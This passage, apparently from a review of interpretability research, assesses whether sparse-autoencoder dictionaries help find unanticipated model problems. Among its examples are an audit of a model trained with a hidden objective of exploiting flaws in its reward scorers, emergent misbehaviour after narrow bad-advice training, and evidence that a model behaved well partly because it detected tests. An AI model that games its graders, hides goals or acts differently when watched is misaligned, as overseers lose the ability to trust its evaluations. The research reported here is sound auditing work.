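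Peng and colleagues describe similar work on proteins. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models that learn from protein sequences, and found latents that predict properties such as whether a protein stays stable at high temperatures. Such latents give biologists hypotheses to test about how a protein's structure affects its function. Peng and colleagues don't report how well a simpler method did on the same problem. Other researchers have used dictionaries to study the human ratings used to train chat models, and found that raters often preferred toxic replies.

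### Auditing models

Developers would most like to discover dangerous behaviour that they hadn't thought to look for. In 2025, Anthropic researchers including Marks trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data.

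The researchers also tried semantic search, a simpler baseline that finds documents by meaning rather than exact wording. According to Marks, it was a good way to investigate the training data. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than the team had realised. The exercise therefore shows that a dictionary can help an auditor, but not that one is necessary.

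In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a dictionary to study a model that began to misbehave in many ways after training on narrow examples of bad advice or insecure code. They compared the activations of the dictionary's latents before and after this training and found one latent, associated with toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere, that strongly affected the behaviour. Turning it up in the original model caused misbehaviour, and turning it down in the retrained model made misbehaviour less common. In the same year, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used the difference in means between good and bad replies to find a direction with a similar effect in a Qwen model. Their method is simpler, but the dictionary also offered a clue about what the direction represents, because researchers could read other passages that activated the latent.

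Anthropic has also used dictionaries in the safety assessments it publishes with new models. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that latents connected with fake or suspicious situations became more active during training. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests its good behaviour depended partly on detecting that it was being tested, which the developers couldn't have established from its answers alone.

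### Where the distinction breaks down

The negative results fit the proposed distinction well. Probing, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that somebody has already named, and so does the probing test on which dictionaries with random directions came close to trained ones. DeepMind's team found its dictionary most useful for noticing the question marks, which nobody had asked about.

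But simpler methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset. They had three language models check a sample, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25 percent of cases. An ordinary linear probe also flagged this kind of labelling error, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI-written text usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space. The researchers could also have learned this by running a linear probe over other text and seeing which tokens it responded to.

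In both cases the dictionary came first and the baseline afterwards, so it isn't clear that anyone would have thought to look without it. Latents also separate patterns that a single probe mixes into one direction, and published dictionaries with searchable labels make this kind of inspection convenient. These are practical advantages, but smaller than the ability to find something that no other method can.

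The distinction also leaves out cases where researchers can name the unwanted property but have no examples that isolate it, which is the problem that matters most to Marks. He attributes only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like these. A linear probe can't help in these cases because it needs labelled examples, so poor results for dictionaries in ordinary probing are weak evidence about how useful they would be here.

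The results from 2026 support the distinction only in part. Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap between dictionaries and prompting in steering towards known concepts, but prompting stayed ahead, roughly as Peng and colleagues would expect. Neither that study nor the faster version of SHIFT tested whether dictionaries are better than other methods at discovery.

Dictionaries also now compete for that role with natural language autoencoders, which helped AI agents find the cause of a model's planted misbehaviour. A fair comparison would give auditors the same model and amount of time, and vary only whether they had a dictionary, a natural language autoencoder or a good search of the training data.
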